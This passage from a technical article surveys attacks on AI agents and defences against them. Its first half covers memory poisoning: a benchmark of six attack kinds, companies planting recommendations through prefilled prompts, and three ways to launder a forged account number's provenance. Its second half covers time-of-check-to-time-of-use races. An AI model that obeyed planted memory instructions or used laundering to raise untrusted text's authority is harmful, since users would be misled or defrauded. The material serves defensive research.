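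By then, the note often no longer shows where it came from. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, finds that when a model merges notes, provenance is usually the first information lost.

Stored memory can cause trouble even without an attacker. In *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026), researchers repeatedly fed an agent's own action log back into its history. The model maintaining the memory created 171 records of permissions based only on the agent's own lines, compared with 4 when the added text was neutral. Unauthorised actions rose by less than three percentage points, but the rate of legitimate actions fell 14.3 points below the control.

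### Six kinds of attack on two agents

Dash and colleagues built a benchmark of 3,240 attacks. In each test, the agent does an ordinary task that involves a poisoned document, email or other text. The researchers then check whether the attacker's claim is in the agent's memory. If it is, they start a new session with a related question and check whether the claim affects the result.

In the table, "written" is the share of attacks that wrote a note to memory, and "used" is the share of those notes that affected the later session.

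| Attack | How it works | OpenClaw: written / used | Hermes: written / used |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explicit command | The text tells the agent to remember something | 18.3% / 44.2% | 42.7% / 86.3% |
| Conditional command | The command takes effect when the user gives a likely reply, such as "yes" | 67.9% / 13.8% | 76.0% / 92.8% |
| Repetition | The text repeats a claim so that compaction treats it as important | 45.1% / 11.3% | 85.2% / 69.9% |
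| Plausible fact | A false policy or preference looks worth saving | 8.3% / 5.9% | 64.5% / 42.1% |
| False precedent | The text imitates a record of a past success | 31.7% / 11.7% | 73.3% / 35.5% |
| Poisoned skill | A harmful step becomes part of a saved procedure | Not applicable | 58.3% / 61.7% |

Multiplying the two rates gives the share of attacks that succeeded from start to finish, which averages about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes across the kinds of attack. Both agents ran the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, so the difference comes from the harness. Hermes saves more readily, condenses its memory after only 2,200 characters, and loads its notes automatically.

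The rates may differ with other models. For email, Slack and web pages, the researchers gave the agent the poisoned text in a labelled block, whereas in real use it would arrive through a tool call.

Detectors designed for prompt injection gave partial protection. The best of the four tested, PromptArmor, caught 67.7% of the poisoned inputs and flagged 1.0% of harmless ones. It caught 84.4% of attacks with recognisable wording but only 42.5% of those written as ordinary facts or records. CommandSans caught 52.3% of poisoned inputs and flagged 45.0% of harmless ones. After retraining on memory attacks, it caught 61.0% and flagged 8.7%.

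### Buttons that plant recommendations

Companies have already tried to plant promotional notes in people's assistants. Microsoft examined AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts meant to do this, from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health and finance. All were real businesses. Microsoft traced the practice to freely available tools for adding such links to a website.

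The links were typically behind a button offering to summarise a page with AI. Clicking it opened the user's assistant with a prefilled prompt containing a request for the summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft counted attempts, and their success varied between assistants and over time, so the figures don't show how many users have such a note in their assistant's memory.

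These links also complicate any defence based on provenance. The company wrote the prompt, but the text arrives through the box where the user types, so a simple harness would record the user as its author. A harness should treat a pre-filled prompt as outside text, at least when writing to memory.

### Three ways to launder a note

Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, argues that the harness has to fix a note's origin when it writes the note. If it tries to work out the origin later, an attacker can make outside text appear trustworthy. Louck calls this laundering and describes three routes, which would look like this with a forged notice of a new rent account:

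- **Summarising.** The assistant rewrites the notice as its own note, "the landlord's account is" followed by the number. The wording is harmless, and nothing in it points to the email.
- **Echoing through a trusted tool.** The assistant sends the number to the bank's account checker, which returns it with confirmation that the format is valid. The number now appears in a result from the bank.
- **Manufactured agreement.** The attacker sends the number in an email, an invoice and a reminder. A system that counts agreeing notes finds three.

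Louck's system, TMA-NM, records one of four origins for every note and gives each origin a fixed level of authority. The assistant may not use a note from outside to justify any consequential action. It may use its own notes to inform its answers, and notes from the user or a trusted tool to justify an action. Anything derived from an outside note keeps that note's restriction, much as a combined label does in FIDES. This includes the output of a trusted tool that the assistant gave outside data, so the bank's reply about the account number's format does not give the number any more authority.

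An outside value can still gain authority if at least two independent trusted sources confirm it or the user approves the specific action. The approval names the tool, account and amount and can be used only once, so an attacker can't substitute another account afterwards.

### What the theorems assume

Let D(x) be the authority that a defence gives to note x, with untrusted < agent < trusted. Let τ be any sequence of the three laundering steps. Louck calls a defence malleable if, for some x and τ:

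D(τ(x)) > D(x)

In other words, laundering raises the note's authority without consent from the user or a trusted source. Louck states three theorems about such defences:

1. A defence is malleable if it decides from a note's content, or from a link to the note's sources that it infers from content. An attack can then get through by storing a note, paraphrasing it and acting on it.
2. If his model doesn't fix origins at the time of writing, an attack can succeed.
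3. If it fixes origins and raises authority only in the two permitted ways, no attack succeeds.

The results depend on several assumptions. The harness must identify the source of text by an authenticated channel, such as a verified connection to the bank, and never by anything written in the text. The attacker must be unable to break the cryptography or control the channel through which the user approves actions. The confirming sources must be independent. In a test with three models, compromising one trusted source let no attacks through, but compromising two independent ones let 67% through.

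Software checked the theorems exhaustively for a model with three stored notes, at most two sessions and a requirement of two confirming sources. The check of the third theorem covered 3,270 possible states. Louck also argues that the third theorem holds for any number of notes and sessions, but only part of that argument is machine-checked. The second theorem covers only what happens when his own design lacks a part, so it doesn't rule out every other design.

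Real software also has to determine which note supplied the account number in a proposed payment. This is easy when the whole number is in one labelled field. But an attacker could evade the check by spreading the digits over several notes for the model to assemble.

Louck tested the design on eight models. The table gives attack success rates.

| Defence | Direct attack | Laundered attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
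| None | 84% | 68% |
| Judging a note by its content | 0% | 68% |
| Tracing a note's sources | 0% | 47% |
| Labels within one session | 84% | 68% |
| TMA-NM | 0% | 0% |

Louck wrote the competing defences himself. The version with session labels treats stored memory as clean, so it does no better than no defence. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about systems that store labels with their notes, as SPA does. TMA-NM also stopped every attack in 96 episodes with Mem0, a memory product that rewrites notes as it stores them. Without a defence, half of the attacks on Mem0 succeeded.

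### MemLineage and the weak link

*MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) proposes a system of the same name that keeps a fuller history. The system signs each note to show who wrote it and records the note's parents, which are the notes and documents in the context when the model wrote it. A signature alone isn't enough, because if the agent summarizes a forged notice, the summary still has the agent's valid signature.

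Each parent has a weight between 0 and 1 for how much it influenced the new note. Trust levels run from 0 for trusted to 3 for external, and a note takes the worst level among its influential parents:

trust(note) = max trust(p), over parents p with weight(p, note) > τ

Here τ is a threshold that the developer chooses. If no parent exceeds it, the note counts as trusted.

This default can make an untrusted note trusted after several rewrites. Suppose the first rewrite has a weight of 0.9 and each later one is 30% weaker than the one before. The fifth then has a weight of 0.9 × 0.7⁴, or about 0.22. With a threshold of 0.3, its link to the previous note no longer counts, so the forged account number becomes trusted.

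Developers can avoid this by giving every parent a weight of 1, as Ouyang and Hou did in their main tests. This causes label creep, where one outside email restricts every note written from that context. A model that estimates the weights would restrict fewer notes, but an attacker can try to influence its estimates. Ouyang and Hou acknowledge this risk and suggest that cautious developers treat notes without an influential parent as untrusted. When Louck made that change in his own version of such a system, the success rate of attacks by summarising fell from 78% to zero. Attacks through a trusted tool still succeeded 74% of the time, and the system refused every legitimate action whose sources were unclear.

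In Ouyang and Hou's scripted tests, MemLineage stopped all three kinds of attack, while signatures alone stopped one. They also tested live models, which summarised an outside document in one session and used the summary in another. With GPT-5.3-Codex, the attack succeeded in 5 of 20 trials without a defence and in none of 20 with MemLineage. With so few trials, the attack's true success rate against MemLineage could still be as high as 16%.

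Both systems can restrict a whole note because of one bad source. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) presents PPMF, which assigns authority to each claim separately and requires more authority for riskier actions. If a note combines a due date the user gave with an account number from an email, only the account number loses authority.

### One false account number from email to payment

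Suppose a forged notice reaches the user on 3 March, and the user asks for the rent to be paid on 1 April. The table shows where the false number goes and where a rule could stop it. The two-week limit is only an example.

| Stage | What happens without the rule | Rule | How the number could still get through |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Writing | The assistant saves the number as a useful fact | Only the user and the bank may supply payment details for memory | The user tells the assistant to remember everything in the notice |
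| Storing | The note gives the number and no source | Software records "outside email, 3 March" in a separate field | The harness mistakes outside text for the user's |
| Merging | A model combines the note with genuine ones about the flat | Each claim keeps the label of its least trusted source | The harness loses track of what the model read |
| Waiting | The note remains until 1 April | Payment details from outsiders expire after two weeks | The attacker sends another notice in late March |
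| Reading | The number returns in the system prompt | Outside notes return as labelled data | The model uses the number anyway |
| Acting | The assistant pays the thief | The payment needs two independent trusted sources or the user's approval | The user approves without checking |

The writing rule stops the attack earliest, but it also prevents the assistant from learning a real new account number from a letter. The acting rule lets the assistant keep the number and tell the user about it, but this requires an accurate label, which depends on the rules for storing and merging.

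Expiry is a weaker protection. In Louck's tests, attacks on an undefended agent succeeded 51% to 61% of the time, whether zero or eight other sessions passed before the agent used the poisoned note. An expiry date therefore helps only if the note expires before the agent would use it. Microsoft advises people who have clicked questionable links to consider resetting their assistant's memory, which also removes useful notes. Deleting only the bad note may not be enough, because a later summary can contain the same claim. A record of which earlier notes each note came from, such as MemLineage's, would help the harness find those copies.

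### Useful facts lose authority too

Like CaMeL's payment policy, the acting rule treats a new account number the same way whether it comes from an honest landlord or a thief. Louck reports that TMA-NM allowed every legitimate action that an undefended agent allowed, but this result covers only actions that trusted sources had confirmed. When a legitimate action rested on an outside document alone, TMA-NM always prompted the user first. Without confirmation by trusted sources, utility fell from 96% to 77%.

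How much work this creates depends on how often two independent trusted sources exist, a question Louck leaves to future research. A large company might check a supplier's account against its own register and a bank's service. A tenant with a private landlord probably has neither, so the assistant has to ask about each new account. An agent that maintains servers would have to ask much more often if most of its information comes from manuals and web pages.

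MemLineage can avoid some of these questions by replacing an untrusted value with a trusted one. If the assistant proposes paying the account number in the notice, the harness can substitute the account number on a bill from a verified source. On six banking tasks with attacks, the agent completed five with substitution and four when the harness only refused. If no trusted value exists, the harness still refuses the payment.

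Limits on actions also leave the assistant's answers open to manipulation. Louck's design lets an outside note influence what the assistant tells the user, as long as the assistant shows where the note came from. The planted recommendations that Microsoft found can work through answers alone, because the user reads the advice and makes the purchase. Rules about what can be written to memory therefore matter more against these recommendations than limits on actions.

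## The time-of-check study: acting on outdated readings

The bank balance in the rent assistant's context is too high because it dates from before the user's €900 card payment. It would still pass most of the checks described so far, because it came from the bank and a label would correctly mark it as trusted. Files, prices and permissions can also change after an agent reads them, and nothing in the text of an old reading shows that it is out of date.

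### A race from operating systems

Security engineers call this problem "time of check to time of use", or TOCTOU. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains the classic case on Unix systems. A privileged program checks that a file is safe to use, then opens it by name. Between the two steps, an attacker can make the name point to a different file, so the program opens a file it never checked.

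A programmer can prevent this by opening the file first and doing everything else through that open file, which stays the same even if the name changes. Alternatively, the operating system can combine the check and the use into one atomic operation, meaning one that nothing can interrupt.

Jiang and colleagues apply the same idea to agents that browse the web. Let s_c be the state of a page when the agent observes it and s_u its state when the agent's action reaches it. Bind(a, s) is the button or value that action *a* refers to in state *s*. The agent has a problem if:

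s_c ≠ s_u and Bind(a, s_c) ≠ Bind(a, s_u)

For example, "buy at the displayed price" may refer to $500 when the agent reads the page and $700 when it acts. A new advertisement at the bottom of the page also changes the state, but it is usually harmless because the action still refers to the same thing.

An ordinary program usually takes a tiny fraction of a second between check and use. An agent takes longer for several reasons:

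- **Slow reasoning.** Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, measured the time from screenshot to action on ten desktop tasks with Claude Opus 4.6. It averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23.
- **Long plans.** If the rent assistant reads an email at step 10 and pays at step 90, the 80 steps take nearly nine minutes at that average.
- **Waits for approval.** According to Anthropic's *Tools reference* for Claude Code, permission prompts stay open however long the user is idle. A user who returns from lunch may approve an action based on readings from two hours earlier.

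### "Mind the Gap"

Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, present what they describe as the first study of this problem in language-model agents. From AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks, they kept the 66 that need at least two tool calls and reviewed the correct sequence of calls for each by hand. They labelled a task vulnerable if one call read something, such as a calendar, and a later call assumed it hadn't changed. Of the 66 tasks, 56 were vulnerable. When GPT-4o planned the tasks, 55 of its plans contained the same pattern.

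These figures show how often agents check something and use it later, but not how often this causes harm. A calendar rarely changes in two seconds, and the researchers didn't measure how often an agent would act wrongly after a change.

They tested three countermeasures.

| Countermeasure | How it works | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt rewriting | A model rewords the user's request to discourage plans with a gap | Vulnerable plans fell from 55 to 53 |
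| State monitoring | GPT-4o labels risky pairs of tools in advance, and software stops the agent before it completes such a pair | Detected 25% of vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's own solutions and 14% in the agent's |
| Tool fusing | One new tool makes both calls in a risky pair | The average gap on Slack tasks fell from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds |

Rewriting probably did little because the requests were already explicit and left the planner few choices. The monitor used only the tools' descriptions, not the user's request or the agent's plan.

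With all three in place, the share of completed runs with a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. Lilienthal and Hong don't explain how the 12% fits with gaps in 55 of 66 plans. They may have counted only the runs that the monitor flagged, since 14% of 55 is about eight, which is 12% of 66.

Fusing works better because it removes the time the model spends reasoning between the two calls. The model can't consider the first result before the second call runs, so the developer has to write the decision into the tool, for example "pay only if the balance covers the rent". Lilienthal and Hong call the fused tools atomic, but another program can still change something in the 0.07 seconds between the calls.

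Few others have studied the problem. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a July 2026 survey, lists only "Mind the Gap" and the browser study by Jiang and colleagues in this category, although Xu's paper had appeared by then. Ordinary benchmarks don't reveal the problem. *Always-On Agents* notes that they count a payment as correct if it completes the task, even if the information behind it later proves outdated.

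### Outdated screens

Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source browser agents on nine artificial pages and five real websites. In one test, the agent had to buy a ticket if it cost at most $600, and the price rose from $500 to $700 while the agent was planning. Every agent failed on at least one kind of change. Agents that identified buttons through the page's code could often handle a moved button, while those that clicked at screen coordinates did not. Neither approach protected against changed prices or expired login codes.

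In *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch*, Su, Shao and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens without an attacker. They built NightWatch, a small model that watches the screen while the agent reasons. It can interrupt the agent when something important changes, cancel an action whose target has changed, and signal when a page has finished loading. The table compares it with Xu's method, which checks the screen just before each click. The agent ran on MiMo-V2.6-Flash, and the web tasks used pages that change on their own.

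| | Desktop steps based on an outdated screen | Desktop tasks completed | Web tasks completed | Time per desktop task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No check | 17.4% | 66.3% | 39.5% | 666 s |
| Xu's check before each click | 12.2% | 67.3% | 33.3% | 701 s |
| NightWatch | 8.3% | 68.0% | 44.2% | 615 s |

The drop in outdated steps is more convincing than the gain on web tasks. When Su and colleagues rebuilt the unprotected agent's fixed pauses in their own software, the agent completed 33.3% of the web tasks instead of 39.5%, so a difference of five points could be chance. But cancelling actions clearly had an effect, since without it the share of web-task actions whose target had changed rose from 3.6% to 15.9%.

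Xu's check did poorly on the web tasks because it compares pixels and so can't distinguish a harmless refresh from a change that matters. In Xu's own tests, the check took less than 0.1 seconds and caught changes visible on the screen, but almost none of those hidden in a page's code. A harness that can query a service directly should therefore compare the service's data rather than pixels.

### Outdated memories

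Stored notes can be months out of date. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested memory search with 468 real facts that had changed, such as which team a cyclist rides for. Similarity search returned an outdated version first in 53% of cases, because the old and new statements match the question about equally well.

Sorting the top two results by date put the current version first in 92.5% of cases. But the old version usually stayed in the context, and one of the two models that read the results answered less accurately after the sorting. Overwriting the old fact avoids this, provided the software recognises that both statements are about the same thing. A method that matched full names returned the current fact first in 97.2% of cases, but in only 16.9% when later statements used short names.

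Sometimes a fact changes but no text states the new version. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 scenarios in which a later remark makes an earlier one obsolete without mentioning it. For example, a user who cycles to work says months later that they have broken a leg, then asks for a commuting plan. The best model answered 55.2% of the questions correctly. Models often found the newer remark but failed to act on it.

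An expiry date on stored notes wouldn't solve this, because the user could break a leg the day after the assistant saves the note. The assistant can't look up whether the leg is broken the way it can look up a balance, so it has to ask the user.

### Refreshing before a consequential action

Before a consequential action, the harness can refresh the facts behind it:

1. **List the facts the action depends on.** For the rent, these are the amount, the landlord's account number, the balance and the user's request. The payment also depends on something the context may never mention, namely that nobody has paid this month's rent yet.
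2. **Read each one again from its source.** A stored copy isn't enough. Claude Code's web-fetching tool keeps pages for 15 minutes by default, so a second fetch at 9:02 could return the page from 8:50.
3. **Compare versions.** A version can be a number, a modification time or a hash, which is a short code computed from the content. If the source provides none of these, the harness can compare the values themselves.
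4. **Plan again if a relevant fact has changed.** Otherwise, act immediately.

The refresh should come after the user's approval, since waiting for approval may take longer than all the other steps. If a fact behind the approval has changed, the harness should ask again.

Ordinary software should do the comparison, because a model can receive new information and still act on the old. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, tested two small Qwen models on tasks where a later event made an earlier note wrong. The models acted in line with the event mainly when they reasoned just before acting. An accurate table of the current state didn't have the same effect. Larger models may do better, but the harness should itself cancel the old action and have the model reason again from the new facts.

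Clearing old tool results from the context removes text by age without checking whether a fact has changed, so it can't replace this procedure.

### Conditional writes

Even a careful refresh leaves a short gap between the last reading and the action. The service can close the gap with a conditional write, which makes the change only if the data is still at the version the caller read:

pay(amount, account, expected version *v*) succeeds only if the current version is *v*

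The service compares the versions and makes the change in one atomic operation. Many web services support this through the standard HTTP header If-Match, which contains the version that the client last read. If the data has changed since then, the server returns an error and doesn't make the change.

Suppose the user has also told the assistant to leave at least €200 in the account. The account must therefore hold at least €1,350 before the assistant can pay the €1,150 rent. The bank gives the balance a new version number after each transaction.

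| Time | What happens | Balance at the bank | Balance in the context |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8:05:00 | The assistant reads the balance | €1,900, version 41 | €1,900, version 41 |
| 8:40:00 | The user pays €900 by card | €1,000, version 42 | €1,900, version 41 |
| 9:02:00 | The harness refreshes, finds a new version and cancels the payment; the assistant asks the user for money | €1,000, version 42 | €1,000, version 42 |
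| 9:04:00 | The user moves €500 from savings | €1,500, version 43 | €1,000, version 42 |
| 9:05:00 | The harness refreshes again and finds enough money | €1,500, version 43 | €1,500, version 43 |
| 9:05:01 | A €200 subscription payment leaves the account | €1,300, version 44 | €1,500, version 43 |
| 9:05:02 | The harness sends the rent payment | €1,300, version 44 | €1,500, version 43 |

With an ordinary payment, the bank checks that €1,300 covers the rent and pays it. This leaves €150, which is below the user's €200 limit, but the bank doesn't know about that limit. If the payment is conditional on the account still being at version 43, the bank refuses it because the account is now at version 44, and the assistant has to reconsider.

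A strict version check also blocks the action when the change is harmless. If someone had paid €20 into the account at 9:05:01, the bank would still have refused the payment. A better condition for this task would be "pay only if at least €200 remains", which the bank would have to check in the same operation as the payment.

Few banks, if any, offer their customers such conditions. The user could get similar protection by keeping the rent in a separate account that nothing else draws on. On an ordinary website, the best an agent can do is check the page as late as possible before acting. Jiang and colleagues' defence records changes to the page while the agent plans and cancels the action if it finds any. This shortens the gap between check and action from seconds to hundreds of milliseconds, but they acknowledge that software on the user's side can't guarantee atomicity.

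### How Claude Code handles changed files

Before version 2.1.208, Claude Code rejected any edit to a file that had changed on disk since the model read it. The model had to read the file again before editing it.

The current rule is looser. To make an edit, the model supplies the old text and its replacement. If the file has changed since the model read it, Claude Code still allows the edit when the old text matches the current content exactly and unambiguously. It then tells the model that the file contains other changes. If the old text doesn't match this way, the model must reread the file.

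This avoids refusals over unrelated changes but can miss a related one. Suppose a budget file lists the rent as €1,150 and leaves the total blank. After the agent reads the file, a flatmate changes the rent to €1,200. The agent then fills in a wrong total based on €1,150, and the edit goes through because the blank line hasn't changed. The notice about other changes gives the model a chance to correct the total.

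Even with the strict check, another program could save a change between the check and the edit unless the tool locks the file, because ordinary file systems don't offer conditional writes based on a file's contents. Claude Code's tool for overwriting whole files offers less protection because it has no old text to match. Since version 2.1.228, newer models can in some cases use that tool on a file they haven't read in that session.

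### Choosing what to refresh

Refreshing everything would slow the agent and fill its context. A fact is worth refreshing if the expected loss from skipping it exceeds the cost:

p × L > c

Here *p* is the chance that the fact has changed enough to matter, *L* is the loss if the agent acts on the old value, and *c* is the cost of another reading. If changes arrive at random at an average rate λ, the chance of at least one during time *t* is:

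1 − e^(−λt)

Suppose the account averages one transaction every four hours. The balance then has about a 21% chance of changing in the 57 minutes between 8:05 and 9:02. If one change in ten makes the payment fail, and a failed payment costs €20, skipping the refresh costs about 42 cents on average. One more call to the bank should cost far less.

Refreshing the balance two seconds before the payment reduces the chance that it changes in between to about 1 in 7,200. That is small for one tenant, but across a million payments, about 140 would still use an outdated balance, and a conditional write would catch all of them.

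Refreshing can also save time. NightWatch completed desktop tasks faster than the unprotected agent because it removed unnecessary waiting. The cost of calls to the main model rose only from 2.10 to 2.16 cents per task, but the watcher needed its own graphics processor. It also can't help when a page changes faster than the agent can reason, because every plan is out of date before the agent can act on it.

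### When a fresh reading contains new hostile text

Each refresh brings in another tool result. A website could show a harmless page on the first visit and a prompt injection on the second, after the user has approved the action. The harness can limit this risk by having software fetch only the field it needs, since a balance that must be a number can't contain an instruction. The model doesn't need to reread a longer text if its hash is unchanged. If the text has changed, the harness should label it by source like any other tool result and void earlier approvals.

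An attacker can also block an agent by constantly changing a page, so that the agent keeps replanning without acting. After a few attempts, the harness should stop and ask the user.

The newest value may also be the least trustworthy. If the harness refreshes the landlord's account number from the latest email about the rent, a thief can substitute his own number by sending an email after the landlord's. The harness should refresh the number from the bank's list of saved payees, even if an email contains a more recent one.
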